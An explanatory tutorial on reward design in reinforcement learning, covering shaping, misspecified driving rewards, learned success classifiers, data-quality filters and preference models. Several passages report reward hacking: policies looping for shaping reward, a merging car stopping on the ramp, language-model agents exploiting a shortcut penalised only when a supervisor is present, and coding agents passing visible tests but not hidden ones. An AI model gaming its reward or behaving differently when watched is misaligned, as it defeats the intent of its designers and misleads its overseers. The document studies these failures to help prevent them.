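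If a reward leaves out a criterion, the policy gets no reward for meeting it. A car rewarded only for progress may accelerate and brake hard, because passenger comfort doesn't affect its return. A criterion can also measure the wrong thing. If progress means the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and declines the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second.

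Double counting can be hard to remove when two terms only partly overlap. A collision penalty and a repair bill both include damage to the car, but the penalty also covers injuries and the bill also covers wear. The designer has to keep both terms and count the damage to the car in only one of them.

### Rewards for progress

Some tasks give a reward only at the end, and a policy that starts by acting at random may never reach it. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for apparent progress, which is called reward shaping. This can speed up learning but also change which policy is best. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist that earned reward for riding towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward forever.

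The same could happen in data cleaning if the policy earns a point for each defect it removes. If one of its operations can create duplicates, the policy could keep earning points by repeatedly adding a duplicate and deleting it.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the extra reward. A safe form starts from a potential $\Phi$, which is a number that the designer assigns to each state, usually higher for more promising ones. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

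$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an episode of $T$ steps, nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of the starting state, $\Phi(s_0)$, is the same for every policy, so it can't change how the policies rank. If the task never ends, the other term shrinks to zero. If the task does end, the designer can set the potential of every final state to zero.

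For the cleaning policy, let the potential be minus the number of defects, and let $\gamma = 1$. Adding a duplicate now loses a point, and deleting it only regains that point. If the table starts with three defects, the extra rewards add up to 3 by the end of the episode, even for a policy that does nothing. They can therefore guide learning, but only the rest of the reward determines which finished table is best.

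*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that extra rewards of any other form may make a worse policy rank highest, unless the designer knows more about the task. Muslimani and colleagues later showed that, in tasks without a fixed end, the safe form preserves both the best policy and the whole ranking of results from the same starting point.

### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, most from leading conferences and journals. They studied ten of these closely, usually with help from the people who wrote them.

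Thirteen of the 19 used shaping, and another two arguably did. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, and one penalised changing lanes, which would discourage the car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 were among the ten that the researchers studied closely. None of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or gave a reason to think the shaping was safe.

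For the ordering check, the researchers compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could compute both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return. A designer can easily write such a reward by accident. If each kilometre earns 1 point and a collision subtracts 3, a car that crashes halfway through a 10-kilometre trip earns 2 points, while a parked car earns none.

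The other two rewards passed this check but failed the risk check. Even the strictest of the nine would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't apply.

One argument for small crash penalties is that a car crashes constantly early in training, and with a realistic penalty it might learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. This shaping is temporary, so the final policy is still subject to the reward people want.

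Eight teams told the researchers how they had designed their rewards. All eight had adjusted the weights or criteria by trial and error until the policy was satisfactory.

### Tuning by trial and error

Practitioners outside driving also design rewards by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward.

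The reward defines the task, so if the designer changes it to help one algorithm, it may not suit another and may no longer describe the task. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases: tuning a separate shaping reward, and correcting the main reward when the designer has learned from a policy's behaviour something about what the task requires.

Booth and colleagues used a game called Hungry Thirsty, in which a player moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The player is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. At each step, thirst has a 10% chance of returning. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible, so the researchers could check any reward against the number of steps without hunger.

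A reward for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers trained a simple algorithm on each of 5,196 candidate rewards and ranked the candidates by the game score that the player collected during training. When they repeated the experiment with a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.99, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards. Five of the six pairwise correlations lay between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth was 0.25.

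These scores cover all of training, so a reward that produces a good policy slowly still ranks low. The experiment therefore shows that a reward can suit one algorithm and not another, which is different from describing the task wrongly.

A study tested both problems with 30 people who had studied or used reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards led to the right behaviour, but when they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. The other 16 (53%) failed to encode the task. One participant's reward worked with neighbouring corners, but with opposite corners its best policy was to stay by the water and go hungry. A cleaning reward that works on tables with few gaps could likewise fail on tables with many.

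Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of experts overfitted their reward to their algorithm, or 15 of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. A participant counted as overfitting if a reward they had tried and dropped did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is loose, because someone who tried several rewards had several chances to be counted as overfitting. The 53% figure is stronger evidence, because the researchers computed which behavior each submitted reward favors without relying on the participant's algorithm.

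Almost all participants (97%) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the game's own score.

### Judging single steps

The main cause of the invalid rewards was a misunderstanding of how the algorithm uses the numbers. Most participants (83%) gave each state a number based on how good it was, but the algorithm adds these numbers up over the whole episode. Only 30% of participants mentioned this adding up.

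One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Each number looks sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. Walking from the water to the food while only hungry earns 0.3 per step, or 2.7 in total. Thirst takes ten steps to return on average, so the player eats about ten times and earns 10. Walking back hungry and thirsty loses 9. The whole trip earns 3.7 in 28 steps.

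If the player stays at the water instead, it earns 0.3 on most steps and loses 1 on roughly one step in ten, when thirst returns, for a total of about 4.8 over 28 steps. The trip also goes this well only if the player reaches the food without getting thirsty, which has a 39% chance of happening. So the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and keep drinking, as Booth and colleagues found.

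The same mistake can favour quick deletion in data cleaning. Suppose the reward at each of six steps is the current quality of the table. Deleting every doubtful row at once gives a quality of 0.8 at all six steps, for a return of 4.8. Careful repair raises the quality from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1, for a return of 4.5. Repair produces the better table but has the lower return. Rewarding only the quality of the final table would fix this.

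Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, list discounting as another source of misaligned rewards. Suppose a repair earns 1 at the sixth step and a deletion earns 0.9 at the first. With a discount factor of 0.99, the repair is worth 0.95, more than the deletion, but with a factor of 0.9 it is worth only 0.59. The designer should therefore check the reward with the same discount factor used to train the policy.

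### When a better policy makes things worse

A reward may seem fine while the policy is weak and then fail as the policy improves. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this with nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin treatment and an Atari game. For each reward, they trained policies of different sizes and measured both the flawed reward and the true one.

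| Flaw | Example | Rewards tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong measure | Average speed instead of journey time | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near a merge | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it fell suddenly at a certain policy size. In one traffic simulation, cars had to merge onto a highway, and the reward was the average speed of all cars. Small policies merged and slightly disturbed the traffic. Larger ones stopped their own car on the ramp so that the many cars on the highway could keep moving. One stationary car lowers the average speed only a little, but its own journey time grows for as long as it waits. Tests on small policies alone would not have revealed this problem.

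Some of these results depend on what counts as the true reward, though the traffic results are more clearly failures. In the insulin simulation, the larger policies reduced the patient's health risk, but Pan and colleagues scored them on cost to a patient with little money. In the COVID simulation, the larger policy kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average. It scored worse because it imposed restrictions early, which the true reward treats as politically damaging.

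The table also slightly understates the risk of wrong weights. In the Atari game, using larger policies with the misweighted reward did no harm, but training for longer eventually lowered the true reward.

The flawed reward correlated positively with the true one in most cases, even for the trained policies, so checking the correlation would not have caught most of these problems. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Each of their detectors did poorly on at least one task.

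Results from experiments with language models are more mixed. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted a set of small grid games from 2017 so that language models could play them as text. Some of the games have a flawed reward and a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. They trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the games.

In one of these, the reward deducts points for a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden measure always deducts them. The two smallest models ended with hidden scores near zero. In two of three runs, a model with 7 billion parameters reached a reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The largest model reached a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. The hidden score therefore rose with model size, unlike in the cases Pan and colleagues describe, but even the largest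 model's hidden score was about 15 points below its reward.

In another game, Boat Race, a player earns points by crossing arrows on a circular track, and a hidden score measures progress around the track. After training, the models stepped on and off a single arrow. Models of the two largest sizes earned about 22 points, with a hidden score near zero. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, because the models found the nearest points and never tried a lap. But a much larger model completed laps without any training and earned only 24 points, with a hidden score of 48. Completing laps earns barely more than stepping back and forth, so more exploration might not have helped. Running the ordering check before training would have revealed this flaw.

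*SpecBench* (2026) evaluated coding agents on visible and hidden tests. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests. Stronger models also did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, though it never disappeared. *SpecBench* attributes this to stronger models being better at working out the intent behind the specification. That ability probably accounts for much of the difference from the 2022 results, because the policies in those simulations had no description of the task apart from the reward. A language model that cleans data can read what the data are for, but it may still score well on the visible checks without serving that purpose.

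### The case for writing the reward anyway

Researchers found most of these flaws because the rewards were short enough to read. A designer who sees that a crash subtracts only 3 points can change that number. Designers can also apply the ordering and risk checks to a learned reward, but if the reward fails them, there is no single number to correct.

People may also write better rewards with help. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight weights for a simulated moon landing. Six of them saw the agreement score from the 2025 study after every change, and policies trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time. The other five saw only the returns, and their policies succeeded 20% of the time. The groups were tiny, and the spread of results in the second group implies that one person's reward worked almost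 every time while the other four almost never did. Tuning was also laborious. Practitioners made an average of 44 changes with the score and 50 without it.

Even beginners can write simple rewards. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) found that people without AI expertise specified rewards about as well as goals, although they strongly preferred goals.

To make weights less arbitrary, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every criterion in money. Even the risk of death can be given a monetary value, as when the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million for 2020. For a mailing list, the designer could estimate the cost of sending a letter to the wrong address and the cost of losing a customer by deleting them from the list.

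Some tasks don't need precise weights. In Selder and colleagues' simulations of arm movements, changing the weight on distance from the target by a factor of 100 made little difference to success when there was no effort penalty. Leaving out a term mattered much more. Without the distance term, the arm rarely found the right button, and without the completion bonus, it reached the button but failed to press it properly.

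The researchers then used what they had learned to write rewards for two new tasks. On a typing task, their policy made errors on at most 10% of characters after two million training steps. Earlier work had needed five million steps and a more complicated training procedure to get below 10%. On a task with a remote-controlled car, the policy trained with both the distance term and the bonus succeeded every time, while the one trained with distance alone succeeded 40% of the time and the one trained with the bonus alone never succeeded.

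This agrees with the results of Pan and colleagues, where wrong measures did more damage than wrong weights. A designer with limited time should probably spend more of it choosing the criteria than fine-tuning the weights. But Selder and colleagues could see whether the arm had pressed the button. In a cleaning project with no reference data, a designer could vary the weights just as widely and still not know which settings had worked.

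## Learning the reward from outcomes labelled good or bad

People can often recognise a good result without being able to write a formula for it. A charity's fundraiser, for example, may tell whether a cleaned list of donors is fit to use by looking through it. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, make the same point about robots. One of their tasks was to drape a cloth over a box. When they based the reward on the gripper's distance from its final position, the gripper moved straight there without draping the cloth, because the formula didn't measure the cloth.

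The alternative is to use a classifier as the reward model. It learns to predict whether people would label an outcome good or bad.

### From labels to a reward

Let $s$ be an outcome, such as a finished table, and let $y$ be 1 if a person labelled it good and 0 if they labelled it bad. The classifier takes $s$ and outputs a probability, $p(\text{good} \mid s)$. Training adjusts the classifier to minimise the cross-entropy loss over $N$ labelled outcomes:

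$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\,y_n \log p(\text{good}\mid s_n) + (1-y_n)\log\big(1-p(\text{good}\mid s_n)\big)\Big]$$

For a good table, a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. If people label seven in ten tables of some kind as good, the loss is lowest when the classifier predicts 0.7 for that kind.

The reward is the logarithm of this probability:

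$$R(s) = \log p(\text{good}\mid s)$$

The reward is 0 when the classifier is certain the outcome is good, −0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and −4.61 at 0.01. Raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the reward as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1, so a policy whose tables are all poor can still learn which are less poor.

The designer must also choose when to give this reward. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so a policy that receives $\log p$ at every step learns to make the outcome good at every step. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, point out that this suits tasks like balancing, and derive a different objective for events that need to happen only once. A table only has to be good at the end, so the simplest choice is to compute $\log p$ once, on the finished table. This also removes the incentive to quit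 early that the policy would have if it received $\log p$ at every step, since $\log p$ is never positive.

### How labels replace weights

Suppose the classifier uses only two criteria, the accuracy $A$ of predictions from the table and the share $K$ of rows kept:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_A A + w_K K$$

Training fits $w_A$ and $w_K$ to the labels, so nobody has to choose them. Of the two tables compared earlier, one has accuracy 0.90 and keeps 60% of its rows, and the other has accuracy 0.80 and keeps all of its rows. If people accept the first and reject the second, the classifier can fit both labels only if $w_A$ is more than four times $w_K$. The labels therefore set the trade-off between accuracy and rows kept. They also set $b$, which determines how good a table must be to pass.

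A neural network can learn rules that no weighted sum can express. If three tables score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two criteria, no weights between 0 and 1 put the balanced table first. But if people label the balanced table good, and label the two lopsided tables and a poor one at (0, 0) bad, a network can learn to accept only the balanced table. The poor table's label is essential because the other three labels also fit a much simpler rule, that lower scores are better.

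The classifier can also take the table as input instead of named criteria. But to spot the toy table's invented age of 88, a person or a classifier would need to see the original alongside the finished table, because 88 is an ordinary age.

### Why false positives do the most damage

A false positive is a bad outcome that the classifier accepts. Suppose a policy that has only just started learning produces 10,000 candidate tables, of which 20 are good. The classifier accepts 90% of the good tables (its recall) and only 1% of the bad ones:

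| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tables | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Bad tables | about 100 | about 9,880 | 9,980 |

The classifier is right about 99% of the tables, but only 18 of the 118 it accepts (15%) are good. For even half of the accepted tables to be good, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.18%. This problem could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary test, because if the test set had equal numbers of good and bad tables, 99% of the accepted ones would be good.

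Training a policy makes this worse. All 118 accepted tables earn a high reward, so the policy learns to produce whichever kind is easiest. For example, if nobody labelled a table in which every gap is filled with the column's most common value, the classifier may accept such tables. The policy can then produce one every time, and the share of good tables falls from 15% towards zero.

The two good tables that the classifier rejects matter much less, because the policy can still succeed with any good table that the classifier accepts.

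### Using the policy's own outcomes as negatives

Fu and colleagues' method, VICE, keeps retraining the classifier on whatever the policy currently produces:

1. Collect examples of good outcomes. The method needs no examples of failure.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Train the classifier to tell the good examples from the policy's states, with all the policy's states labelled bad.
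4. Train the policy on the reward from the updated classifier.
5. Repeat from step 2.

If the policy starts filling every gap with the most common value, many such tables enter the next round of training with the label "bad". None of the good examples looks like them, so their score drops and the policy no longer earns a high reward by filling gaps this way.

The method also labels the policy's real successes as bad, which sounds self-defeating. To see why it can still work, suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of good examples and policy outcomes. The best possible classifier then gives an outcome the score

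$$D(s) = \frac{f_{\text{good}}(s)}{f_{\text{good}}(s) + f_{\text{policy}}(s)}$$

where $f_{\text{good}}(s)$ and $f_{\text{policy}}(s)$ are how often $s$ occurs among the good examples and among the policy's outcomes. A trick that never occurs among the good examples scores 0. A real success does occur among them, so its score stays above 0. If the policy ever produces exactly the same mix of outcomes as the examples, everything scores 0.5 and the policy has nothing left to exploit. Fu and colleagues use a version of this formula that includes the policy's probability of choosing each action. This lets them separate out an estimate of $\log p(\text{good})$, which serves as the reward.

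They tested the method on three simulated tasks. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over five runs, so lower is better:

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Crawl to a goal 3 m away | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Push an object to a goal | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The fixed classifier learned from good states and from states reached by a random policy. On the crawling task, the policy trained with it ended almost as far from the goal as it started. In the maze, the difference between the fixed classifier and VICE was smaller than the variation between runs.

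On two of the tasks, VICE did better than a reward based on the true success signal. That signal gave a point only inside the goal region, while the learned reward could rise as the policy got closer to it.

VICE treats good outcomes as bad if they don't resemble the examples, so it needs many examples. These experiments used between 500 and 10,000 per task.

### Asking people about the highest-scoring outcomes

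Singh and colleagues found a cheaper source of corrections. They call their method reinforcement learning with active queries:

1. Train a classifier on a small set of labelled outcomes.
2. Train the policy for a while with $\log p$ as its reward.
3. Of all the states reached since the last question, pick the one with the highest score and ask a person whether it is a success.
4. Add the answer to the labelled set, update the classifier and continue from step 2.

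A common rule is to label the cases where the classifier is least certain. The researchers tried this and got poor results, because the classifier needs to avoid false positives rather than be accurate everywhere, and false positives are by definition among the states it scores highly. In the example with 10,000 tables, a randomly chosen table has a 1% chance of being a false positive, while an accepted table has an 85% chance.

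The two methods also work together. All the policy's states serve as negatives, and whenever the user answers "yes" about a state, it is added to the good examples. The set of good examples grows to include kinds of success the user didn't think of at the start.

Singh and colleagues tested the methods on a real robot arm that learned from camera images alone. For each task, the user supplied 80 images of successful outcomes. The percentages are success rates over ten trials:

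| | Push a mug onto a coaster | Drape a cloth over a box | Put a book on a shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the user | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Time on the robot | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Own states as negatives | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Questions only | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ten trials are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the difference between 60% and 100%, but the fixed classifier clearly failed on every task. The researchers also repeated each experiment five times in simulation. The combined method did best overall there too, and its results varied less by the end of training.

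The questions covered well under 1% of the robot's steps. The researchers also trained the classifier on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion, so that the reward rose gradually instead of jumping at the moment of success.

In the bookshelf task, the shelf had several empty slots, and the robot usually learned to use the nearest one. A reward based on a single picture of the goal would have forced it to use the same slot every time.

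Seventy-five questions would take longer to answer in data cleaning. A person can judge a photo of a mug in a second, but might need half an hour to check a cleaned table.

### What robot-learning systems use now

Many robot systems still train one success classifier per task, often with a simpler method than VICE. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) typically steer the robot by hand to collect 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes about five minutes. If they notice false positives or false negatives, they collect more examples of those.

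Their classifiers are generally more than 95% accurate, but a classifier that rejected everything would be 83% accurate on this mix of examples. The classifiers also judge about 120 images per attempt, since the 1,200 examples correspond to about ten attempts. If the false-positive rate were 1% per image and errors were independent, 70% of failed attempts would contain at least one false success.

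Even so, the policies reached 100% success on tasks such as inserting a memory card and assembling a shelf, most after one to two and a half hours of training. They started from human demonstrations, and on most tasks a person could take over when the robot went wrong. This probably kept the policies close to situations the classifier had seen. *PAKT* (2026) also uses a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks and gives a reward of 1 when the classifier's output is above 0.85 and 0 otherwise.

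Other developers want one reward model that works for any task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods, all of which use large pretrained models in some way. Some predict success or failure, while others estimate progress or compare attempts.

Recordings of robots show mostly successes, so developers often create negative examples by playing a video backwards, cutting it short or pairing it with the wrong instruction. But a reversed video of a robot placing a cup doesn't look much like a robot dropping one. Liang and colleagues note that a classifier can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negative examples cover.

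*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. It used balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depends on whether two parts are touching. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to predict success, and mistaking a failure for a success is the more harmful error for a reward.

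General-purpose models mostly did better than models trained to detect robot failures. *TOPReward* (2026) reports a similar result on 279 attempts. A general model with no reward training ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time, against 93.0% for a model trained to detect success. These figures look much better than FailBench's, but they come from a single collection of recordings and measure ranking, which doesn't require choosing a cut-off.

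### Quality classifiers for language-model training text

Developers of language models use learned quality scores on a huge scale to choose web pages for training. Two influential classifiers from June 2024 did not learn from human ratings of pages collected for this purpose.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the FineWeb-Edu classifier. A language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The developers instructed it to add up points criterion by criterion and to focus on school-level knowledge, so that highly technical pages wouldn't get the best ratings. They trained the classifier, a much smaller model, on 410,000 of these ratings and tested it on the other 50,000. It reached an F1 score of 82% at picking out pages rated 3 or higher. Because Llama's ratings counted as the right answers, this score measures agreement with Llama, not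 with people.

The developers then scored 15 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) and kept the pages that scored at least 3, about 1.3 trillion tokens. To test the filtering, they trained language models on filtered and unfiltered text. Filtering raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of science questions.

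The DCLM classifier, described in *DataComp-LM* (2024), was trained on texts labelled by their source. The positive examples were synthetic instructions and answers from the OpenHermes 2.5 dataset, along with high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The negative examples were random web pages. The human judgements involved were votes by Reddit users, who were not assessing the posts as training data.

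The developers trained a simple text classifier on about 400,000 documents, half positive and half negative, and kept the 10% of web pages it scored highest. They then trained language models on those pages and tested them on 22 tasks, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers. The average score was 41.0, but it fell to 35.7 when the positive examples came from Wikipedia instead, so the choice of examples mattered a great deal.

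Later projects mostly refine these recipes. *MiniCPM4* (2025) combines them, using pages that a language model scored above 4, the two DCLM sources, and textbook-style material. It also improves its classifier over several rounds. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tests multilingual classifiers by training a one-billion-parameter model on the text each one selects.

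In some projects, people label pages mainly to test the classifiers. Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, had 15 people rate 511 documents. They used the ratings to choose the three language models that agreed best with people, and those models then labelled the training data in 35 languages. For *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), the developers compared three classifiers using yes-or-no labels that people gave to samples of Arabic text.

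Filtering by a score selects from web pages that already exist. Unlike in reinforcement learning, no policy learns to write new pages that score highly, so a false positive gets into the training data only if somebody happened to publish it.

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of pages that the filter would have rejected now passed. Some of this gain may be deserved, because a well-organised page is easier to learn from. But a policy trained to improve web pages, with this score as its reward, would probably learn to imitate an encyclopedia long before it learned to correct facts.

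The DCLM classifier may have a similar bias. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examines some of its odd decisions and suggests that the classifier gives lower scores to news articles because they are not in question-and-answer form.

### Choosing the labellers and writing a guide

The people who will use the data are the best ones to label the outcomes. If an auditor and someone training a prediction model would label the same table differently, a classifier trained on both sets of labels suits neither of them. The designer can instead train a separate classifier for each use or include the intended use in the input.

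Labellers also need the right evidence. In FailBench, cropping each video to the part that showed the outcome improved the best model by about two percentage points without retraining. For a cleaned table, the equivalent would be to highlight the cells that changed.

A written guide helps, but labellers can misread it. Ali and colleagues gave their labellers the same instructions that Llama had received for FineWeb-Edu. In a pilot, some still misunderstood the task, so the researchers added a training session before the main study.

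Language models are much cheaper labellers than people, but their labels may reflect different standards. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had people rate 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu criteria, the ratings averaged 0.77 points below a Llama model's. The researchers chose pages whose scores had changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

### Measuring and using disagreement

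Having several people label the same outcomes shows how clear the task is. In Ali and colleagues' study, three people rated each document from 0 to 5, and at least two of them gave the same rating for 78.5% of the documents. If they had chosen ratings at random, this would have happened 44% of the time, though the researchers call the agreement high. For 86% of documents, the highest and lowest ratings were at most two points apart. That includes any document rated 2, 3 and 4, which one person would reject and the other two would keep if the cut-off were 3.

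*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) lists common ways to settle disagreements, including a majority vote, a decision by an expert and a discussion among the labellers. Another option is to keep the disagreement as a soft label. If two out of three people accept a table, the designer can set $y = 2/3$ in the cross-entropy loss, and the classifier learns to predict a probability near 2/3 for such tables. Soft labels seem better for a reward, because a majority vote would label a doubtful table as a certain success.

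### Choosing negative examples

Random failures are usually too easy to tell apart from successes. A classifier that has only seen good tables and empty ones can separate them by counting rows. Near misses are more useful, such as a table that is correct except that one column has slipped down a row. The designer can make these by damaging good tables, but the damage may leave traces that real errors don't, and the classifier may learn to detect those traces. FailBench raises this concern about manufactured robot failures. Including real mistakes too, especially the policy's own, is therefore safer.

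The proportion of good to bad examples changes what the classifier's probabilities mean. Good outcomes are often rare. In the FineWeb-Edu ratings that Ali and colleagues started from, only 11 of roughly 450,000 pages had a 5. Developers often train on a more even mix so that the classifier sees enough good examples, as with DCLM's equal halves. But suppose a classifier trained on equal halves gives a table 0.9, which means odds of 9 to 1. If only 20 in 10,000 tables are really good, the correct odds are

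$$9 \times \frac{20}{9{,}980} \approx 0.018$$

which is a probability of about 1.8%. This correction doesn't change the order of the tables, so keeping the top 10% gives the same result with or without it. It does change which tables pass a fixed cut-off such as 0.85.

### Ratings or yes and no

Yes-or-no labels are quick to give, but they fix the standard at the time of labelling. If labellers give ratings instead, the designer can change the standard later by moving the cut-off. *GneissWeb* (2025) notes that lowering the FineWeb-Edu cut-off from 3 to 2 increases the text kept from 1.3 to 5.4 trillion tokens, with no new labels.

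Ratings also distinguish an excellent table from one that is barely acceptable, so a policy can keep improving after its tables become good enough. But people use scales differently, and one person's 3 may be another's 4, so Ali and colleagues judged their models by whether they put documents in the right order rather than by whether they gave the exact ratings. Comparison labels avoid this problem because the person labelling only chooses the better of two results.

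A cleaning project could reasonably use both kinds of label. Labellers could rate the first batch of tables, while the standard is still uncertain, and answer yes-or-no questions in later checks on the policy's highest-scoring tables, where they only need to decide whether the score is a mistake.

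## Learning the reward from comparisons between outcomes

A person who labels a cleaned table as good or bad has to decide how good is good enough, and may decide differently from one day to the next. Comparing two tables avoids that decision. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, report from experience, without a measurement, that people find it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially when judging how a simulated robot moves. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

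Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, measured the difference between comparing and scoring, using a language model rather than people as the judge. They ranked ten documents by writing style and asked GPT-3.5-turbo to judge the same documents. Its judgements had a rank correlation of 0.79 with their ranking when it compared the documents in pairs, and 0.61 when it scored each one from 1 to 10. The test was small, but the paper also cites research in psychology and education suggesting that people agree more with themselves and with each other when they compare.

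A single comparison contains less information than a rating, because it doesn't record how much better the winner is. A reward model can recover some of that difference from how often people choose each outcome.

### From choices to scores

The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each outcome has a hidden score $r$, and the probability that a person prefers outcome $A$ to outcome $B$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

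$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. To train a reward model, the designer minimises the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice that people actually made:

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

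| Score gap in favour of A | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the person picks A | Loss if the person picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

If 100 people compare a table with its gaps filled in to one with rows deleted, and 73 prefer the filled one, the average loss is lowest when the filled table scores 1 point higher. The amount of disagreement therefore indicates how far apart the two scores should be. If all 100 agree, a larger score difference always lowers the loss, so the scores can drift apart without limit. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers usually train on the comparisons only once to avoid overfitting.

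The model also assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, it predicts that 88% will prefer A to C. But no set of scores can represent preferences that form a cycle. For example, people might prefer A to B because A is more complete, B to C because B is more accurate, and C to A because C keeps more rows.

### Why the zero point is arbitrary

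Adding 10 to every score leaves the gaps between scores the same, so it changes neither the predictions nor the loss. Three bad tables could score −1, 0 and 1, or 99, 100 and 101. A high score therefore doesn't mean a table is good enough to use, and the designer still needs some tables labelled good or bad to find a cut-off.

If people only compare cleaned versions of the same table, the scores for each original table can have a different zero point, so you can't use them to tell whether a customer database ended up cleaner than a list of donors. The same problem arises with language models when people only compare answers to the same question.

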